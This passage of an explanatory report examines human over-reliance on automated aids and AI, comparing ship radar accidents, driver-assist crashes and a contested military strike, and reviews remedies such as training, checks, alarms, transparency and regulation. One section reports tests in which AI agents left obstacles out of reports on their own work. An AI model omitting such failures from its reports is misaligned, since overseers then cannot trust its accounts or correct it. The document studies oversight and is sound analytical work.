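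Sometimes such records exist but the public cannot see them. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from the reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the software stopped for an obstacle that was not there, could no longer drive, or stopped for some other reason. They also can't judge whether a driver had time to move the car.

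### The Minab school strike

Military targeting raises the same questions about supervision, but there is even less public evidence. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. A strike on a school in Minab during the war killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame that strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

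Palantir disputes this, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

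The three alleged causes are different errors. If the intelligence was out of date, the software could have passed on an old record without error, as an AIS receiver passes on a destination that someone typed in weeks ago. If officers ignored warnings, the case is closer to that of the Helge Ingstad, where an officer heard a correct warning and did not act on it. Over-reliance on AI would mean that someone accepted the system's output without a check that the system's limits made necessary. All three could be true. Until investigators publish what the system displayed and what the people approving the strike knew, Minab can't be called an established case of over-reliance.

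Amodei's point about the final decision also doesn't establish how much checking went into that decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Ten teams sharing the work equally would have had about 14 minutes for each target. Planners may have examined many of the targets long before the war, so these figures do not show that anyone rushed. But extra time would not have helped a reviewer who had only the same outdated record.

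### How an AI assessment differs from a radar track

An ARPA gives only a few figures about an echo, calculated in a way that has changed little since 1979. AI systems that perceive, plan or write reports cover far more, and their supervisors often have less information for judging any one output.

| | Radar track | AI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Published error limits | Yes, for steady tracking | Usually average test scores, not limits for each case |
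| Raw data | The echo stays on the screen | Varies; the supervisor may see only the conclusion |
| Behaviour after an update | Must still meet the standard | Can improve on one task and get worse on another |
| Stated confidence | None beside the figure | Sometimes a percentage or a phrase such as "likely" |
| Explanation | None | Sometimes, in fluent prose |
| Report of its own obstacles | Must warn of a lost target, not of a target swap | Depends on the system and its instructions |

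The ARPA limits are loose, but an officer can at least look them up. An AI system's average score is less useful, because it does not show which cases the system gets wrong.

A stated confidence can mislead in the same way. A system is well calibrated if the things it rates as 95% certain turn out to be true 95% of the time. Suppose a system identifies 1,000 objects, each with a stated confidence of 95%:

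| Conditions | Objects | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 900 | 890 | 99% |
| Fog | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

This system is perfectly calibrated overall, but in fog it is wrong four times in ten while still displaying 95% confidence. A supervisor who took that figure at face value would trust the system too much in fog, when they most need help. The ARPA limits have a similar gap because they do not apply while either ship is turning, but the standard states that exception.

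Raw data let an officer catch errors that the computer cannot. After a target swap, the vessel that the computer has stopped tracking still appears on the screen as an echo without a vector. Drivers have a better source, the view through the windscreen, but it helps only if they are looking. NOAA's pilot lost much of his raw data when he switched off the cameras. In targeting, a recent picture of the building would serve the same purpose, but an old one would contain the same error.

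Updates to an AI system weaken the evidence that its supervisors have gathered from experience. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Someone who has watched 300 correct assessments therefore has fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, at least for cases like those. After a substantial update, that evidence is about the previous version. Repeating the test would take another 300 cases, and if the developer updates the system every few weeks, supervisors may not see that many before the next update.

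An explanation can help or harm, depending on whether the supervisor can check it. If an AI assistant on the Helge Ingstad had told the officers that the lights were a platform because they looked like a platform's, it would have given them nothing new to test, since they already thought so. If its reason had been that the range was closing at exactly the frigate's own speed, two radar range readings would have disproved it.

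A supervisor can mistake a well-written explanation for independent confirmation of an AI's assessment. If the same model wrote both, they can share the same error, so their agreement proves little, as when two screens show the same position because both take it from one satellite receiver. None of the ship or road accidents described here involved a machine that persuaded its supervisor with reasons, so this danger is supported by argument rather than by accident evidence.

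### When a system leaves out what went wrong

Supervisors also need to know when a system can't perform its task. A driver who sees fog still can't tell how much of the road the car's cameras are detecting. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which Tesla's self-driving feature failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. In April 2026, Condon reports, the agency moved the investigation to a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

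A similar problem arises when AI agents describe the tasks they have carried out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

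These tests show that an update can make a system better behaved in one respect and less informative in another. A supervisor who knew only that the overall results were similar would have had no reason to read the new model's reports more sceptically. The models were doing tasks and reporting on them, not tracking ships or cars, so the tests don't show that a collision-avoidance system would conceal that its camera was blocked.

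The effect of an omission can be worked out with invented figures. Suppose an obstacle blocks part of the work in 10% of tasks, and the system never reports an obstacle that was not there. Then

chance of a hidden obstacle = (0.1 × share not mentioned) / (0.1 × share not mentioned + 0.9)

If the system leaves out one obstacle in ten, about 1.1% of its clean reports omit one. If it leaves out four in ten, about 4.3% do. Clean reports look the same in both cases, but they are almost four times as likely to be misleading in the second.

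An AI agent's summary of its own work is more like a junior officer's report than anything radar produces, because a radar plotter does not write summaries. When the Royal Majesty's second officer falsely reported a buoy, the master could not have known the report was false without checking for himself. Supervising an AI agent may therefore be more like supervising officers on watch than reading an instrument.

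### Which marine errors carry over?

| Error at sea | With an AI system | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting an output beyond its limits | Carries over | NTSB's findings on BlueCruise |
| Switching off a safeguard that reacts to harmless things | Carries over | VICAR 602 |
| Mistaking the mode | Probably carries over | Possible at Katy, not established |
| Relying on old or typed-in data | Probably carries over | Alleged at Minab, not established |
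| Counting one source twice | Probably carries over | An assessment and its explanation can share an error |
| Ignoring a correct warning | Probably carries over | False alarms teach people to ignore any system |
| Going faster because the aid is on | Uncertain, but may carry over | The Philadelphia driver was speeding, perhaps for other reasons |
| Attaching data to the wrong ship | Changes | Software makes the match, often out of sight |
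| Never selecting an echo for tracking | Changes | Designers' assumptions decide what the software follows |
| Fitting a warning to a mistaken picture | Changes | The software may have supplied the picture |
| Reading a relative vector as a true one | Mostly disappears | The system can display its conclusion directly |
| Making a mistake in plotting by hand | Disappears | The computer does the plotting |

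People supervising AI systems avoid some of these errors, mainly those of reading and arithmetic. If a system displays "this ship will pass 0.2 miles ahead", the supervisor has no vector to misread. But the software still has to convert between relative and true motion, and if a programmer gets this wrong, the supervisor sees only a false statement with no sign of doubt. The supervisor can't discover the mistake by looking at the screen again, as an officer who misread a vector could.

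With AI systems, the designer rather than the supervisor also decides what to track. Modern driving software follows everything it detects, so a driver can't fail to select a hazard for tracking, as the Helge Ingstad's officers did. But the software's categories and thresholds determine what counts as a hazard. Uber's test car, for example, kept reclassifying the woman it was about to hit. A supervisor may never learn that an object was visible to the sensors but missing from the software's prediction.

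AI assessments may make mistaken beliefs about a situation harder to correct. On the Helge Ingstad, the helmsman saw the lights differently from the officers. If every member of a team receives the same AI assessment at the start of a watch, fewer people will form an independent view. But software that tracked the lights from the moment they began to move would have contradicted the officers' view several minutes before the collision. Which effect is larger depends on how often the system is right when the crew are wrong, and no accident investigation has measured that.

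Drivers also have much less time to act than watchkeepers. A watchkeeper who sees an echo at 12 miles, closing at 40 knots, has 18 minutes to take a second bearing. A driver doing 70 miles per hour who looks up when a stopped car is 150 metres ahead has less than five seconds. A habit of verifying the display could have saved several of the ships, but it would come too late on the road, where over-reliance leads drivers to look away before there is anything to check.

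## Which remedies work?

After accidents, the shipping industry adopted most of its remedies for over-reliance without comparing ships that had them with ships that did not. The evidence for these remedies is mostly reasoning about whether they would have interrupted a known error. Researchers have tested some newer ideas in experiments, such as displaying a collision-avoidance system's reasoning.

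### Radar and ARPA training

The international convention on seafarers' training, known as STCW, requires deck officers to learn radar plotting. They must also learn to use automatic radar plotting aids (ARPA) unless they serve only on ships without them. The syllabus covers tracking delays, accuracy and the dangers of relying on ARPA too much. IMO's radar standard requires new sets to include simulated targets for practice and instructions that explain the limits of tracking.

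Training works best on errors that come from not knowing what a function does. The Costa Atlantica's officers misread a trial manoeuvre because they did not understand it, and nobody on the Wahkuna could use the radar's plotting functions. Training is less effective against habits. The Ovit's officers had all taken a course on their model of electronic chart but still sailed with its alarms disabled.

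Training can let people experience an aid's errors or only warn them that errors occur. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, compared the two approaches with 24 people running a simulated industrial plant. Participants who had seen the automated adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, though still not completely. For a ship's officer, the equivalent would be a simulator exercise in which a yacht slows down and the plotter shows a false passing distance for several minutes. The study suggests this would help, but it was small and did not involve ships.

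### Checking the echo and the bearing

An officer can check a displayed CPA by taking compass bearings of the other ship. In the earlier collision example, the target is six miles away and the relative speed is 17 knots. The real CPA is zero, so the bearing stays at 045°. If the plotter wrongly shows a safe pass, the bearing ought to change by the following amounts:

| Displayed CPA | Expected change after 6 minutes | After 12 minutes | After 18 minutes |
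|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 miles | 1.0° | 3.2° | 13.6° |
| 0.5 miles | 1.9° | 6.2° | 24.6° |
| 1 mile | 3.7° | 12.0° | 40.9° |

If each bearing may be wrong by a degree, two bearings taken six minutes apart will reveal a false closest point of approach (CPA) of one mile. Detecting a false CPA of a quarter of a mile takes about 12 minutes, by which time the ships are 2.6 miles apart. The check takes longer to reveal smaller errors, which is another reason to keep a wide passing distance.

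In fog, the officer has to take the bearing from the radar with an electronic line, for which the standard allows an error of one degree. The officer can measure the bearing from north or from the ship's own heading. Only the bearing from north is a reliable check while the ship is turning, as Wylie's example of the ship that kept altering to starboard shows.

The raw echo is the better check on which vessel the figures belong to, because in a target swap the tracking marker moves to another echo and leaves the right one unmarked. The officer can notice this only if the echoes are visible, and the radar standard requires that charts laid over the screen not substantially hide them.

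Investigators often conclude that one of these checks would have revealed the danger, as they did for the Lancelot. The geometry supports this conclusion, but nobody has measured how often taking bearings prevents accidents. Checking also takes time. At 15 seconds per bearing, an officer who checks ten ships every six minutes spends two and a half of those minutes on it. In heavy traffic, officers have to choose which ships to check, and the Ice Rose's officers chose wrongly.

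### Labels for modes and sources

IMO's current radar standard, which dates from 2004, tries to prevent mode confusion by keeping the settings in view. The accidents described earlier suggest how much each label can do, whether or not the ship's own equipment had it:

| What the display must show | Related accident | Would the label have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether trails are relative or true | Ice Rose | Probably not, since the officers had chosen relative trails |
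| Whether a target's data come from radar or AIS | King Arthur | Probably not, since the master misread a correct symbol |
| That a trial manoeuvre is running | Costa Atlantica | Probably not, since the officers knew they were running one |
| That an input is of poor quality | Royal Majesty | Possibly, if it had appeared on the main console |

The standard also requires a permanent label showing the vector mode, the vector length and whether the display is sea- or ground-stabilised. This should help an officer who has forgotten which vectors are on the screen, though it can't help one who knows the mode but not its implications.

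The trial manoeuvre shows how hard this problem is to solve with labels. The standard requires the radar to keep showing each target's real data during a trial because the officer still needs to know about actual dangers. But the Costa Atlantica's officers mistook the real data for the result of the trial. A label beside the figures, such as "present course", would address that mistake more directly than one saying that a trial is running.

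Another requirement is that the radar should not use data marked as invalid and should, where practical, compare its inputs with other sensors, neither of which depends on anyone reading a label. The Royal Majesty's autopilot lacked the first protection, because it ignored the mark that its GPS receiver put on dead-reckoning positions.

IMO's 2019 guidelines on the design of navigation equipment go further, with common names and symbols and a standard default setting that officers can restore easily. They respond to complaints, heard by British and Danish investigators, that makers used different names for the same setting and that settings were hard to restore. The remedy is sensible, but there don't yet seem to be any accident figures that show its effect. Officers could also trust a default that does not suit their ship, as with the 30-metre safety contour.

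### AIS as a supplement to radar

Under IMO's guidelines, AIS supports radar tracking and does not replace it. This advice is meant to limit reliance on data that another ship has measured or typed in. The radar standard gives AIS the same role, "to complement radar".

MAIB criticised the watchkeepers on the ANL Wyong and the King Arthur for giving AIS figures priority, but the equipment standard makes that the default. Changing the default would probably do more than repeating the advice not to prioritise AIS, because many officers leave settings as they find them.

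According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), rules allowing the VHF data exchange system as an alternative to AIS should enter into force in January 2028. The new system is more secure because it can authenticate messages, which makes it harder to impersonate a ship. But authentication would not reveal that a ship's satellite receiver had been fed false signals, because the false position would arrive in a genuine message.

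### Managing alarms

Alarm management means deciding which conditions should sound an alarm and giving the rest lower priority. It is meant to stop crews from ignoring or disabling alarms that are nearly always false. The radar standard requires a clear indication of what caused each alarm. It also requires that radar and AIS targets have the same limits for closest point of approach (CPA) and time to CPA (TCPA), so that one ship doesn't set off two alarms at different times. Marine Link reports that an IMO committee has approved a 2025 Code on Alerts and Indicators.

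The designer or officer still has to trade warning time against nuisance alarms. If two ships are closing at 24 knots, a time limit of one minute, like the one on the Ice Rose, sounds the alarm when they are 0.4 miles apart. A limit of 12 minutes sounds it at 4.8 miles, but also for many ships that would have altered course in the meantime. Ranking alarms can make the early alert quiet and save the loud one for a danger that persists, but it does not remove this trade-off.

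There is little evidence that making chart alarms quieter stops crews from silencing them. The Kaami's crew still had their buzzers off after the change, but one ship isn't enough to conclude that it failed, and nobody appears to have published counts of silenced alarms from before and after.

### Showing the system's reasoning

Designers of collision-avoidance software hope that people will supervise it better if it is transparent, meaning that they can see what it has detected, what it plans and why. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, started with very little transparency. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, played supervisors of eight ships. When the system called for help, they went to a simulated bridge and found a suggested route drawn on the electronic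 chart. They had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre, and the autopilot would follow the route unless they intervened.

An experienced navigator had prepared the routes in advance, although the students believed that they came from a real system. In four of the eight scenarios, the route was deliberately worse than it could have been, though it would not have caused a collision. Afterwards the students rated the system from 0 to 100:

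| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Importance of understanding the system's reasoning | 87 |
| Trustworthiness | 58 |
| Ease of understanding how it reached its suggestions | 59 |
| Comfort in relying on it for critical decisions | 44 |
| Understanding of how it builds its picture of the situation | 40 |

Two of the seven said the system had never misled them, although half its advice was poor. The students generally found suggestions involving one other ship easy to understand, because they could explain them using the Collision Regulations. Suggestions involving several ships were harder. In one scenario, with two ships approaching from starboard, the suggested route passed behind the first and then turned to port to give the second more room. Students thought it passed ahead of both.

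That misunderstanding is natural, since a line on a chart shows where the ship will go but not where the other ships will be by then. All seven students asked for a way to fast-forward the situation and see the outcome. Four wanted to know which rules the system was applying, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account. The fast-forward function would closely resemble a trial manoeuvre, so its designers would have to avoid the confusion seen on the Costa Atlantica.

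The study by Madsen and colleagues helps identify what supervisors cannot understand, but it does not show that transparency works, because it had no comparison group and reported ratings rather than how often students accepted the poor routes.

Later experiments measured situational awareness itself, with mixed results. *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. In 2024, van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency could improve seafarers' awareness, but the effect seemed to depend on how complex the traffic was and how much of its reasoning the system showed. In 2025, Madsen, Brandsæter, van de Merwe and Park found that transparency did not improve all three levels of awareness equally, and that designers need to fit the display to what people can take in.

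Workload and performance matter too, because a supervisor might understand more but act too late. An earlier review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, mostly of experiments outside shipping, found promising gains in awareness and performance without extra mental workload. But that can't hold for an unlimited amount of information. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word explanation takes 25 seconds to read, which is over 40% of the minute that Madsen's students could count on. An outline of the predicted tracks would probably help them more than a paragraph.

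Understanding a suggestion is also different from checking it. If the system has missed a fishing boat, a clear account of how its plan avoids the other two ships may make the plan more convincing. Marking the ships the system has considered would help the supervisor catch this error, because they could look for a radar echo without a mark.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. It targets automation bias, since someone who has already looked at the evidence can compare the machine's answer with their own.

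In *To trust or to think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting AI advice with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the advice, and others had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. People disliked the designs that most reduced over-reliance, and the benefits were greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

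That experiment involved no danger and no approaching ship. The Antwerp survey also asked seafarers to decide before seeing the advice, but it had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so it could not show whether deciding first prevents mistakes.

Committing to an answer could weaken automation bias but make officers more likely to hold to a mistaken first judgement, as those on the Helge Ingstad did despite a correct warning. A better procedure might ask the officer to record a measurement, such as the range and compass bearing, and predict how they will change. The measurements could then show that the officer's first judgement or the machine's was wrong.

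### Matching supervision to the vessel

The NTSB made six recommendations after the Lake Erie collision, in which a remote pilot was only passively monitoring a research craft. According to Schuler, one asks NOAA to match its monitoring to each vessel's actual level of autonomy, surroundings and mode of operation. By that standard, a craft that can hold its position but can't avoid traffic needs a person actively keeping a lookout. NOAA should also test whether the kinds of vessel its craft are likely to meet can detect them.

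A vessel's collision-avoidance software may be switched off, as it was on the VICAR 602, so a supervisor needs to know what the vessel can do in its present mode rather than what its brochure lists.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) tells local commanders to gather details of a vessel's sensors, control modes, operator training and procedures for intervening. Operators should also explain how they will keep a lookout. The list omits which safety functions will be off during a test and who will perform them instead, information that would have been directly relevant to the VICAR 602.

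The guidance also imposes no binding requirements, and the United States has no specific rules on autonomous technology for vessels that the Coast Guard does not inspect. The guidance excludes NOAA's research craft up to 35 feet long because Congress exempted them in the defence act for 2026. The 15.7-foot craft in the Lake Erie collision was of this kind. The Coast Guard can still intervene over an immediate safety concern, but otherwise any remedy has to come from NOAA's own procedures.

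The Coast Guard encourages owners who test these systems on inspected vessels to record hours of use and alarms received. With enough records, researchers could calculate rates of false alarms and accidents instead of relying on collisions alone.

### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, IMO adopted a voluntary international code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. IMO expects to adopt a compulsory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032. A committee meeting in December 2026 is due to restart work on how to gather experience with the voluntary code. *MASS Code*, an article from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, quotes one of the body's members as expecting slow progress.

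IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* includes human oversight and control among its objectives, and the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore. The more practical protections concern the machine's limits. Each ship needs a defined "operational envelope" that sets out where and in what conditions it can operate safely, and each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its own limits. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a planned "fallback state" that avoids harm while the problem is dealt with.

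This addresses the cause of over-reliance, because the supervisor does not have to notice every limit unaided. But a system can only detect limits that it can measure. It can compare the wind speed with a maximum, whereas a tracker that has confused two ships has no reading that would reveal the error. The fallback state can also be dangerous. The craft on Lake Erie was holding position when a motor boat ran over it. Under the code, owners should assess the risk of each fallback state and show that it works.

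Two other provisions match problems described earlier. During trials, owners should add protection beyond the system they are testing, which the VICAR 602's testers needed. They should also reassess the ship's operating plan after a software change. A control centre approved for one ship may need its approval reviewed if it takes on a second.

The code would not have covered any of the three recent collisions involving uncrewed vessels. It applies to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, as the U.S. Coast Guard notes, though IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable.

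### The EU's human oversight article

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people from a distance by face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

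This article of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU institutions then moved to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers fewer systems than its wording suggests. It does not apply directly to marine equipment or cars, which come under separate EU product laws, although the Commission must take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 would therefore not have governed most of the systems in the accidents described here.

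Warning people about over-reliance is also a weak remedy by itself. ARPA training has included such warnings for decades, and Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that people learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it can. The rule requiring two separate confirmations is more concrete, but it works only if the second person doesn't see the first one's answer.

### Can someone who rarely intervenes be a safeguard?

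All of these supervision rules depend on a person noticing a problem and acting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that people can't watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens, and that they lose the skill to take over because they seldom use it. They must then take over in the situations that the automation can't manage, which are usually the hardest. The Berlin simulator study, in which students using autopilot knew less about what came next, supports the first part of her argument.

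Matching monitoring to the level of autonomy does not solve the problem, because the more capable the vessel, the less its supervisor has to do and the less prepared they are to step in. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of remote supervisor. One keeps assessing the ship's information and decides whether to take over. The other stands by until the system signals for help. Bainbridge's objection is strongest against the second, who starts with no picture of the traffic and depends on the system to detect when it is in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, which is when the standby supervisor is needed.

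An unreliable supervisor can still be worth having. Suppose software misses one hazard in 1,000 and a supervisor catches half of those. Together they miss one in 2,000. But if the owner accepts software that misses one in 400 because somebody is watching, the combined system misses one in 800, which is worse than the better software alone. Regulators should therefore treat a supervisor as an addition to a safe system, not as a reason to accept weaker software.

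Employers can also make the job less passive. Supervisors could steer part of each voyage by hand, or practise takeovers in a simulator. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A control centre could similarly add simulated ships to its displays to measure how often supervisors notice a hazard. The simulated ships must never hide real ones, and supervisors must be told immediately afterwards that the ships were simulated.
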